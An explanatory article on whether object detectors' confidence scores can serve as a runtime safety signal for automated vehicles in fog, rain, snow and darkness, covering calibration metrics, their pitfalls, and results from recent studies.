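# Object detector confidence as a runtime safety signal in changing weather

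## What is a detector's confidence score, and why use it as a safety signal?

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it. Automated vehicles use one to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and their path-planning software depends on the list. Each entry has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is meant to express how likely the entry is to be right.

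Fog, rain, snow and darkness make detectors worse. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and found that performance fell by as much as 62.9% on night scenes. A vehicle on the road cannot measure such a drop because it has no ground-truth labels to check its detections against. It does have the detector's confidence scores, so they are an obvious candidate for a warning signal.

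### From image to boxes

For each object, the detector returns a class (such as "car"), a confidence score, and a rectangular box around the object. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) writes this as h(x) = (ŷ, p̂, r̂), where x is the image, ŷ the class, p̂ the score and r̂ the box, given by its centre, width and height.

A confidence score of 0.5 can mean different things from different detectors. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the YOLO family of fast detectors common in driving research, defines confidence as the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. The detector then multiplies this confidence by the probability of the class. *Safety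 Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out a problem with such a product: a score of 50% could mean a 50% chance that a perfectly placed box contains an object, or that an object is certainly there but its box is badly placed, and a vehicle should respond differently to the two. According to *Confidence*, a reference page by Ultralytics, the company that develops current YOLO models, many recent detectors have dropped the separate object term and report only the highest class score.

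Two cut-offs then filter the boxes by score. The detector does not output any box that scores below the score floor, which is very low. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) sets it at 0.001. The system then discards any box that scores below the acceptance threshold, which is much higher. Ultralytics ships YOLO26 with a default of 0.25. Raising the acceptance threshold can only remove boxes, starting with the lowest-scoring ones.

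### One street scene

A hypothetical frame contains four road users: two cars, a pedestrian at the kerb and a cyclist some way ahead. The detector outputs six boxes with confidence scores above its minimum.

| Reported as | What is really there | Score | IoU with the true box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car in front | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Car | Parked car | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.38 | 0.67 |
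| Pedestrian | Litter bin | 0.31 | 0 |
| Car | Reflection in a shop window | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cyclist | Cyclist | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too low. The boxes share 40 × 80 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 3,200 / 4,800 ≈ 0.67. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds 0.5, the typical cut-off according to *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for finding weak spots in vision models.

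With the acceptance threshold at 0.25, four boxes are accepted. Three are true positives, meaning they match a real object. The fourth, on the litter bin, is a false alarm (a false positive). The cyclist is a miss (a false negative) because its box scored too low. Precision, the share of accepted boxes that are real, is 3/4. Recall, the share of real objects detected, is also 3/4. At a threshold of 0.5, only the two cars remain, so precision rises to 1 while recall drops to 1/2 because the pedestrian is also missed. At 0.1, all six boxes are accepted, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 4/6. A box in roughly the right place but with an IoU of only 0.4 would have counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

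To compare detectors without choosing a single confidence threshold, researchers vary the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall for each class, and take the area under the curve. This area is the class's average precision (AP), and the mean over all classes is mean average precision (mAP). Some benchmarks use only the IoU cut-off of 0.5 (mAP50). Others also average over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, as *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes.

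The street scene has a perfect mAP50 of 1.0 because, within each class, every correct box scores higher than every wrong one. Both real cars score above the reflection, the pedestrian scores above the bin, and no wrong box is labeled cyclist. Yet a vehicle that runs this detector at the default threshold misses the cyclist. Taylor and colleagues object more generally that AP and mAP do not specify the deployed operating point, so a reader cannot tell from them how many objects a vehicle would miss.

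Because mAP depends only on the order of the scores, halving them all would also leave it unchanged, even though the pedestrian's score would fall to 0.19, below the threshold. Whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities depends on calibration. A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Most detectors based on deep learning are not well calibrated, according to *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*. Even perfect calibration would describe only the boxes a detector outputs, because an object with no box has no score.

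### Two uses on the road

The score is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since the detector already computes it and it needs no labels. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys ways a robot can check its own perception after deployment, when nobody is there to supply the true boxes. Many of the alternatives need a second network trained on past failures, a second camera, or a laser scanner to compare the output against. The survey also gives the main reason to doubt the score. Neural networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence when the data differ from their training data, and a detector trained on sunny streets faces such data in fog.

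A vehicle can decide whether to keep a box by comparing its score with an acceptance threshold. The two possible errors differ in severity. A false alarm may make the vehicle slow down unnecessarily, as Taylor and colleagues note, whereas missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision, and nothing at run time reveals the miss.

A vehicle can also use confidence scores to decide whether to keep driving itself. The scores then indicate how well the whole perception system is working, and a low score triggers a warning, a fail-safe mode or a handover to the driver. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies this kind of test to simulated drives. The test requires confidence to reach 0.75 by the time the vehicle is one stopping distance, 25.55 metres, from the object. In a run with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, confidence was about 0.05 at that distance,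 and the paper classes the situation as unsafe.

Regulators have begun to ask about this second kind of decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, is investigating nine crashes in reduced visibility that involved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how the system recognises an obscured view, with "confidence scores, sensor status monitoring" as examples, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and disengage. The request does not establish whether Tesla uses confidence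 scores for this purpose.

The distinction matters because a discount, meaning a reduction in confidence to account for the conditions, makes one decision less cautious and the other more cautious. Suppose the vehicle multiplies every score in the street scene by 0.6 because of fog and leaves the acceptance threshold at 0.25. The litter bin drops off the list, which improves precision, but so does the pedestrian at the kerb, whose score falls from 0.38 to 0.23. If the vehicle instead applies the factor only to the gauge that governs the handover, it gives up control earlier, which is more cautious provided that the driver is ready to take over.

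Such a gauge has its own weakness because it must combine many scores into one. The four boxes accepted at the 0.25 threshold have an average score of 0.58. If fog pushes the pedestrian and the bin below the threshold and lowers the two cars to 0.85 and 0.65, the average over accepted boxes rises to 0.75, even though the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

### The proposal of Khandal and Vidyarthi

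Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) called for discounting confidence to account for weather in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, a workshop paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They objected that engineers score perception systems offline, on labelled test images, and that these scores don't account for how the input changes once the car is on the road. They wanted online metrics that a car can compute without labels while driving, and that indicate when the detector is failing so that control can pass to the driver in time.

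To look for candidate metrics, they trained YOLOv3, a 2018 version of YOLO, on ordinary driving images and tested it on corrupted ones. Some had random noise or blur, and others had artificial fog, snow or sun glare at three strengths. They measured average confidence, AP for each class, the rate of misclassification, and how often a small change to the image flipped a label. They said these metrics were not ready to run in a car. They hoped to use what they learned offline about a detector's robustness to each type and intensity of corruption, for each class, to design online metrics that respond to current weather.

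They made several suggestions on that basis. Glare cut the AP for cars more than for any other class, so they concluded that confidence in such predictions "must be discounted under certain external conditions", but left "the precise mechanism for doing so" to further work. They suggested in their conclusion that fog or snow could automatically raise the minimum confidence the vehicle needs to keep control of the driving. They also suggested a tighter limit on entropy for classes that are rare in the training data. Entropy measures how widely the detector spreads its probability over the possible classes. They added, when discussing average confidence, that a higher threshold would make the perception module's predictions more accurate.

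That last remark is about which boxes to keep, while the stricter minimum in the conclusion is about who drives, and the paper does not separate the two. For a single comparison, multiplying a score s by a discount factor d is equivalent to raising the threshold from τ to τ/d, because d·s ≥ τ holds exactly when s ≥ τ/d. A factor of 0.6 therefore turns a threshold of 0.25 into one of about 0.42. Raising the threshold may well be sensible for deciding when to hand over control, but using it to decide which boxes to accept reduces false alarms while missing more objects, in weather that already makes objects hard to find.

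The glare result also supports a discount less firmly than the word "must" suggests. AP can fall because the detector finds fewer cars, places its boxes less accurately or ranks them worse, so a fall does not show that the scores are too high. If the scores fell in step with the detector's reliability, no discount would be needed, and applying one would count the weather's effect twice. In Khandal and Vidyarthi's tests, average confidence fell only modestly under noise and blur while the misclassification rate nearly doubled, which hints that some discount is needed. But that rate combines misses with false alarms, so it does not establish how large the discount on an accepted box should be.

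### What weather does to the image

Khandal and Vidyarthi made their snow by turning random pixels white and their fog by blurring the whole picture evenly. Real weather is less uniform. Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, and the Koschmieder model, which researchers use to render artificial fog onto clear photographs, describes the effect for each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

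J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, an object 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Fog therefore obscures distant objects first and may barely affect the car in front, which a uniform blur does not reproduce.

Rain, snow and darkness each affect the camera image differently. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes how raindrops scatter and refract light and how snow and ice can block the lens. Drops on the glass distort patches of the image, wet roads reflect headlights, and snow on the ground hides lane markings and changes the background behind objects. In darkness the sensor collects less light, which makes the image noisier, and compensating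 with a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Headlights overexpose parts of the image and leave others black. The vehicle can undo some of these effects. NHTSA's letter counts only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", on the reasoning that wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness and exposure settings with glare.

The input that remains differs from what the detector learned from, a change known as weather shift. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) note in *FogDrive* that in fog this shift affects every learned module downstream of the sensors. Those modules include the part of the network that produces the confidence score.

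## How is a detector's calibration measured, and what can the number hide?

A vehicle can treat confidence scores as probabilities only if its detector is well calibrated. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Its value depends on which boxes they include, what they count as correct and how they group the scores. A detector can have a very low ECE and still be badly overconfident about every box the vehicle acts on.

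### Defining a correct score

Let S be the score of a reported box, and let Z be 1 if the box is correct and 0 if it is not. The detector is perfectly calibrated if

P(Z = 1 | S = s) = s for every s between 0 and 1.

The definition of calibration comes from image classification, where it is easy to apply because a classifier gives each image one scored answer, which is either right or wrong. With a detector, whether a box is right depends on an IoU cut-off that the researcher chooses, and objects the detector misses have no score.

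The choice of IoU cut-off can change whether a detector looks underconfident or overconfident. In the hypothetical street scene, the six boxes have an average score of 0.44. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, four of the six are correct (67%), so the detector looks underconfident. At 0.75, the boxes on the pedestrian and the cyclist no longer count as correct, precision falls to 33%, and the same scores look overconfident. Six boxes are too few to measure calibration, but a stricter cut-off can only lower precision on a larger test set too, which makes any detector look more overconfident.

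Missed objects are the harder problem because the calibration measure leaves them out. Classification research compares confidence with accuracy, which counts correct rejections. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), which evaluates detectors that find tables on a page, explains that this fails for detection because there are far too many places without an object to list them all. Researchers therefore compare confidence with precision, which is calculated only from the boxes the detector reports.

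In *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) call this weaker property local calibration and define a stricter one, global calibration, that covers every possible location in the image. They treat a location the detector does not report as having a score of 0, so a missed pedestrian counts as a calibration error. Only global calibration matches what a driver would want from a safety signal, but almost all published figures measure local calibration.

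### The formulas and what they reward

A test set rarely has enough boxes with a score of exactly 0.80 to check the definition directly. Researchers instead sort the boxes into bins by score, often 10 to 25 of them, and compare average score with precision in each. The detection expected calibration error is

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |precisionⱼ − average scoreⱼ|,

where nⱼ is the number of boxes in bin j and n is the number in all bins. ECE for classifiers is the same formula with accuracy in place of precision, and many detection papers write "ECE" when they mean D-ECE.

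D-ECE takes no account of how well a correct box fits. The location-aware version, LaECE, multiplies precision by the average IoU of the correct boxes. It also computes the error separately for each of the K classes and averages the results, so that plentiful cars do not swamp rare buses:

LaECE = (1/K) Σ꜀ Σⱼ (n꜀ⱼ / n꜀) · |precision꜀ⱼ × average IoU꜀ⱼ − average score꜀ⱼ|.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, illustrate the difference between D-ECE and LaECE with two detected cars whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, the ideal scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, and 0.74 and 0 under LaECE. They prefer a variant, LaECE₀, which drops the cut-off, so the ideal scores become 0.74 and 0.48. They argue that a score of 0 for the second car implies there is nothing there, when there is a car with a poorly placed box.

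A detector generally cannot do well on both kinds of measure. When Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores to minimise D-ECE, D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. For deciding whether to brake, D-ECE with a lenient cut-off seems the better target, because braking depends mainly on whether something is there. A score that combines whether an object exists with how well its box fits brings back the ambiguity criticised in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*.

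Neither measure requires the scores to be informative. If the detector gave all six boxes in the street scene a score of 0.67, its D-ECE at the 0.5 cut-off would be zero, but the scores would no longer distinguish the pedestrian from the litter bin. Calibration error should therefore be reported with a measure of detection performance.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A reliability diagram plots precision against average score, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because fewer boxes are correct than the scores imply, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Kuzucu and colleagues put average IoU on the vertical axis instead and also show the share of boxes in each bin. Their diagram for UP-DETR, a transformer-based detector, shows strong overconfidence and a LaECE₀ of 34.4%.

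The formulas take absolute values, so an ECE of 0.10 can result from scores that are too high or too low. Discounting the scores helps in the first case but makes the error worse in the second.

*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes a signed ECE, which keeps the sign of each gap between accuracy and confidence. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, it showed that the convolutional networks were overconfident and the transformers underconfident. But errors in opposite directions cancel, and the sum reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence. A detector that is overconfident at confidences above 0.5 and equally underconfident below would score zero. The reliability diagram would show both errors, so it is safer than either version of ECE.

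### How a low score floor flatters a detector

Most boxes that a detector outputs have very low scores, and the system never acts on them. Whether they belong in the calculation can decide the result. Suppose a test produces these boxes:

| Average score | Boxes | Share that are real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 60% | 0.30 |

Over all boxes, D-ECE is (10,000/10,200) × 0 + (200/10,200) × 0.30 ≈ 0.006, which looks very good. With an acceptance threshold of 0.25, only the second row remains and D-ECE is 0.30. The vehicle receives only these 200 boxes, and 80 of them are false alarms with a score of 0.9. Of the rejected boxes, 100 contain real objects, compared with 120 of the accepted boxes. If each of these 220 boxes contains a different object, the vehicle misses at least 45% of the objects, and neither D-ECE value reflects these misses.

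These proportions are realistic. Taylor and colleagues obtained 3.34 million boxes, about 153 per frame, from 21,831 training frames of BDD100K, a large driving dataset, using a minimum score of 0.001. Mahin and colleagues' clear-day training frames from the same dataset contain about 13 labelled road users each. Since each object can match only one box, roughly nine boxes in ten must be wrong or redundant.

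Mahin and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for this reason. Their three YOLO detectors had an ECE between 0.01 and 0.02 in all conditions. It was slightly lower at night than in clear daylight, although mAP50 fell by more than half. They conclude that YOLO has the most reliable confidence of the architectures they tested, but they don't report the score floor or the number of bins. If one box in ten scored above the acceptance threshold, an ECE of 0.015 could still mean an average gap of 0.15 among those boxes.

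DETR, the transformer-based detector in the same study, had an ECE of 0.58 at night. If that error is overconfidence, its boxes' scores must have averaged at least 0.58, so they cannot have been mostly near zero. The difference in ECE between YOLO and DETR may be real, or it may partly reflect which boxes each calculation included.

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* that most evaluations did not clearly describe how they treated false alarms, background and missed objects. They also point out that routine clean-up, such as deleting duplicate boxes, changes which detections are evaluated.

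A very high threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, varied the threshold from 0 to 1 for four DETR-family detectors. D-ECE was lowest close to 1, where only a few near-certain boxes remained and the many missed objects did not raise the score. Choosing the acceptance threshold by minimising D-ECE would therefore produce a detector that reports almost nothing.

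### The critique of common protocols

Kuzucu and colleagues examined the protocol that most papers on detector calibration had followed until 2024. This protocol computes D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.30 and average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The two results therefore describe different sets of boxes, and together they don't describe any deployed system.

The choice of fixed threshold also changes which detector or calibration method scores best. Among five detectors tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. *Cal-DETR* (2023), which trains a detector to be better calibrated, beat a simple rescaling of the scores at 0.30 but lost to it at every other threshold Kuzucu and colleagues tried.

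They found two further faults in the comparisons. Earlier papers had put the simple corrections at a disadvantage by fitting them on images from a different dataset than the test images. One such correction raised D-ECE from 12.8 to 14.2 when fitted that way, but lowered it to 1.3 when fitted on images like those in the test. Some of the baseline detectors were also poorly trained. Training one of them for longer and on larger images cut its D-ECE from 13.8 to 2.9 on Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes, without any calibration method.

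Averaging D-ECE over several IoU cut-offs, as benchmarks do for mAP, has also been criticized. A box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of p counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.50, with an error of 1 − p, but as wrong at 0.75, with an error of p. The average error is 0.50 whatever the score, so this measure cannot distinguish a good score from a bad one.

This criticism was aimed at *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023), which had reported such averages. The paper's more lasting contribution is a general definition of calibration in which Z can be any number from 0 to 1 that expresses how correct a box is. Setting Z to 1 above an IoU cut-off and 0 below it gives the property behind D-ECE, while setting Z to the IoU itself gives the location-aware kind. When a paper states its Z, readers at least know what its scores are supposed to mean.

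As a remedy, Kuzucu and colleagues set each detector's threshold on validation data, then compute both calibration and accuracy on the boxes above it. They choose the threshold that minimises the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = (false alarms + misses + Σ(1 − IoU)) / (false alarms + misses + correct boxes),

where the sum runs over the correct boxes. Misses count here, in the accuracy measure, even though they are absent from the calibration error. The results are easy to read: one leading detector, Co-DETR, finds 77.3% of objects with a precision of 89.9%, and its corrected scores differ from the true IoU by 19.3 points on average.

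It is clearly right to evaluate the boxes that the system will use. LRP is less convincing for driving, because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A vehicle maker should measure calibration above the acceptance threshold the vehicle applies, and measure it again if that threshold changes with the weather.

### Bins and averages

Even for a fixed set of boxes, the measured calibration error depends on the bins. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.85 and 95 of them are correct, while another 100 score 0.95 and 85 are correct. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the average score and the precision are both 0.90, so the error is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.9 gives an error of 0.10 in each half. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), a critique of ECE for classifiers, examined how the ranking of methods changes with the choice of bins.

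Narrow bins cause the opposite error when data are scarce. With only one box per bin, a perfectly calibrated box with a score of 0.8 has an error of 0.2 when it is correct and 0.8 when it is not. The average error is 0.32, and all of it is noise. Bad-weather test sets come close to this for the rarer classes. The fog images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 23 buses, and the night images contain 22 trucks. Ten bins would leave about two correct boxes per bin at best, so we could learn very little from a calibration error for buses in fog.

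Popordanoska and colleagues replace the bins with a kernel estimate. For each box, they estimate precision from all the other boxes, giving more weight to those with similar scores. This removes the arbitrary bin edges, and the estimate approaches the true calibration error as the amount of data grows. The user still has to choose how quickly the weight falls as scores move apart, and with only 23 buses, any estimator's result will be uncertain.

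A single average can also hide groups of boxes with opposite errors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes versions of D-ECE that sort boxes by position and shape as well as by score, and reports that calibration is generally worse near the edges of the image than in the middle. In fog, which hides distant objects first, good calibration on large nearby cars could outweigh bad calibration on small distant ones in the average. But the finer sorting needs far more data, because five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 3,125 combinations.

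Calibration can also look good only because the evaluation ignores part of the output. Huseljic and colleagues found that detectors often appear well calibrated on their top class but not on the other classes. If a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter driver", a planner that prepares for both needs both numbers to be right.

### Measures that count missed objects

Conde and colleagues proposed three measures of global calibration. The simplest, the quadratic global calibration score, is

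QGC = Σ(1 − p)² over correct boxes + Σp² over false alarms + number of misses,

where p is the score. In the street scene with an acceptance threshold of 0.25, QGC is 1.57, and the missed cyclist accounts for 1 of that. They report totals and not averages because a detector that outputs many low-scoring false alarms would otherwise look better than one that outputs few, which is the same distortion as in the example with 10,000 boxes. Totals are comparable only on the same images, however.

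A more basic drawback of using QGC to decide on a discount is that it measures more than miscalibration. A correctly calibrated box with a score of 0.5 still adds 0.25 on average, and every miss adds 1, however well calibrated the other scores are. QGC would therefore rise in fog even if the scores of all reported boxes stayed perfectly calibrated and needed no discount.

Their binned alternative, the expected global calibration error, counts each miss as a false alarm with a confidence of 1 and puts it in the top bin. But they weight that bin only by the number of boxes the detector reported there. If the detector reports no boxes with very high scores, as may happen in thick fog, the misses have no effect.

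Park and colleagues average calibration error over real objects instead of predicted boxes. For each object, their object-level calibration error compares the true class with the average class probabilities of all the boxes that overlap it sufficiently. An object with no such box gets an error of 1. The error was lowest at a confidence threshold of about 0.3 for most of the detectors and about 0.5 for UP-DETR, so the measure does not favour a threshold so high that the detector reports almost nothing. Unlike D-ECE, which leaves out missed objects, it leaves out false alarms on empty road, because they overlap no object.

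None of these numbers covers both errors and also isolates calibration. A more informative summary would give the D-ECE for detections above the acceptance threshold, whether those detections are over- or underconfident, and the share of objects missed.

### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 only partly address these criticisms. D-ECE is still common, for instance in the table-detection benchmark and in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026). *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), on detecting people in infrared images, cites the critique by Kuzucu and colleagues but still relies mainly on plain ECE. Mahin and colleagues also rely mainly on plain ECE in their work on weather.

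In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report both D-ECE and LaECE for three-dimensional detection, using 25 bins and averaging over classes. They match boxes by centre distance instead of IoU. For LaECE, the quality of a match falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at two metres. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those from camera images. They also note that three-dimensional detection has no unified benchmark for uncertainty.

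Taylor and colleagues add a check that suits a vehicle better than any overall average. They convert the detector's outputs into probabilities and measure what share of the boxes near each cut are real. A cut is the probability at which the system decides whether to keep a box. On BDD100K validation images, the ECE of these probabilities was only 0.0011. In fog images from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut were real. The probabilities around that cut were too low, so discounting them for fog would have made them less accurate.

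## Do confidence scores still match reliability in fog, rain, snow and darkness?

In fog, rain, snow and darkness, some detectors' confidence scores clearly no longer match their reliability. For others, the published numbers are too ambiguous to tell, and much of the evidence comes from artificial weather. It helps to check two properties separately. One is that average confidence falls as conditions worsen, so that a vehicle could monitor it. The other is calibration, which means that each score still equals the chance that its box is correct. A detector can have either property without the other.

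### Average confidence in artificial bad weather

Khandal and Vidyarthi averaged the confidence of YOLOv3 on driving images, first unaltered and then with random noise, blur or both.

| Images | Average confidence | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.953 | 0.141 |
| Noise | 0.922 | 0.252 |
| Blur | 0.887 | 0.265 |
| Noise and blur | 0.858 | 0.269 |

Average confidence falls least where errors increase most. Noise alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total rise in the error rate but lowers average confidence by only 0.03. Adding blur to the noisy images lowers confidence by another 0.06 and hardly changes the error rate. A vehicle that warned its driver whenever average confidence dropped below 0.90 would have done so on the images with both noise and blur but not on those with noise alone, although the error rates were nearly the same.

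Khandal and Vidyarthi did not publish average confidence for their artificial fog, snow and glare, so their table cannot show how confidence changes as any one kind of weather gets worse.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured how detector confidence changed as simulated conditions worsened. They took 100 ordinary images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and used an image-editing library to add seven effects, including fog, rain, snow and darkness. They raised each effect from 0 to 100% strength in steps of 2.5% and, at each step, recorded the average confidence of four detectors: two versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN (an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them) and a model from the Detectron2 software library.

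The curves differ greatly between effects:

| Effect | Average confidence as strength increases |
|---|---|
| Fog | Declines gradually |
| Rain | Declines overall, with sudden drops at about 40% and 60% |
| Snow | Drops sharply between 0 and 2.5%, then climbs back gradually |
| Darkness | Stays high and level until 90–95%, then collapses to zero |

Only the fog curve changes smoothly, as a gauge should. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the sudden drops in rain and snow to the image-editing software, because all four detectors dropped at the same strength settings. Their inference is sensible, since four different networks are unlikely to share a weakness at exactly 40% rain. It also means that we can learn little about real rain and snow from those curves. The fog curve has no physical scale either. Pettersen and Zhu point out that somebody would first have to match the strength settings to visibility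 in metres or to millimetres of rain per hour.

Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the flat darkness curve, which they do not attribute to the software, that the detectors can work through the night and fail only in darkness more extreme than a car with headlights would meet. Results on real night images contradict this. All five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost at least half of their mAP50 at night. Training may explain part of the disagreement, because Mahin and colleagues trained only on daytime images, while Pettersen and Zhu downloaded ready-made detectors that may have learned from some night scenes. Darkening a daytime photograph also leaves out much of what makes detection difficult at night, such as sensor noise, motion blur and headlight glare.

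Two of the other effects, brightening and added shadows, are more worrying because they changed the detectors' results while confidence varied little over most of the range. Pettersen and Zhu also recorded the lowest strength of each effect at which a detector's main result on an image stopped matching its result on the original. For brightening, this was an average of about 25% for the two YOLO models and 17% for the Detectron2 model. For shadows, it was 10–20% for the same three detectors.

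Some of those changes may be harmless. Pettersen and Zhu kept only the best-recognised object in each image, so a switch from one real car to another would count as a failure. They acknowledge that this may have caused errors. Even so, a flat confidence curve does not guarantee a stable output.

### How the average can rise while objects disappear

As the street scene showed, fog can raise the average score of the accepted boxes by pushing the weakest ones below the threshold. Suppose that on a clear day five real objects score 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, an average of 0.68. Fog lowers all five scores, to 0.80, 0.75, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With an acceptance threshold of 0.25, the vehicle keeps only the first two boxes, so the average rises to 0.775 even though the vehicle now misses three objects.

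Losing the three lowest-scoring objects raises the average score from 0.68 to 0.875, and the drop in the other two objects' scores then lowers it to 0.775. The average rises overall whenever the first change is larger than the second. Fog makes this quite likely, because it hides distant objects first and those often have low scores to begin with.

The table compares several other ways a vehicle could summarise its scores for the same scene. One covers every box above the score floor, including an assumed 148 further boxes scoring 0.01 each. The total of 153 is close to the number per frame that Taylor and colleagues obtained with a score floor of 0.001.

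| Summary of the scores | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Average of accepted boxes | 0.68 | 0.775 |
| Average of all 153 boxes | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sum of accepted scores | 3.40 | 1.55 |

The average of all boxes correctly falls, but the near-zero boxes dominate it. If fog also removed half of those boxes, the average would rise to 0.035 and again suggest an improvement. The highest score also falls, but it describes only the easiest object in the scene. The sum is the most sensitive of the four, falling by more than half. If the scores are calibrated, it equals the expected number of correct boxes on the list, but it falls just as much when the road is empty.

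The selection effect makes both studies of average confidence harder to interpret. Khandal and Vidyarthi do not say which boxes they averaged, so their average may have fallen less than the scores of individual objects. Pettersen and Zhu averaged the best-recognised object in each image, which resembles the highest-score row of the table. Their curves could therefore stay level even if a detector missed most of the other objects.

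Following one object over time avoids the problem because the set of objects stays the same. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* does this in simulation, averaging the confidence of several detectors. In the run with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, confidence rose in sudden bursts as the vehicle approached. Confidence passed the required 0.75 only at 11–12 metres, less than half the stopping distance. In another run, it rose, dropped and then recovered. So a single object's score does respond to bad conditions, but it can be too erratic to decide from one frame whether the vehicle should hand over control. The score is also available only if the detector has found the object.

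### Calibration in real weather

Even if a detector's confidence consistently fell in bad weather, its scores might not match its reliability. Suppose that in clear weather 90% of a detector's boxes are correct and their average score is 0.90, but in fog only 60% are correct. If the average score drops to 0.60, the scores still match reliability on average and need no correction. If it drops only to 0.80, the detector has become overconfident, and if it drops to 0.40, it has become underconfident.

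The most direct evidence on real images comes from Mahin and colleagues. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a separate dataset of real driving scenes. It supplied 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. They measured these ECE values:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
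| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

At face value, the three YOLO models are slightly better calibrated in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather. Faster R-CNN and DETR are poorly calibrated even in clear weather, and worse in all the other conditions.

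The YOLO result is hard to accept as a safety finding because, without a stated score floor, a constant ECE could hide a large change in the boxes that score above the acceptance threshold. An ECE of 0.015 could mean that 10% of boxes score above the threshold with scores that are too high by 0.15, while all the other boxes are well calibrated. At night the detector finds less, so perhaps only 5% of its boxes score above the threshold. If those scores are too high by 0.30 and the other boxes are still well calibrated, the ECE is still 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, even though the overconfidence above the threshold has doubled.

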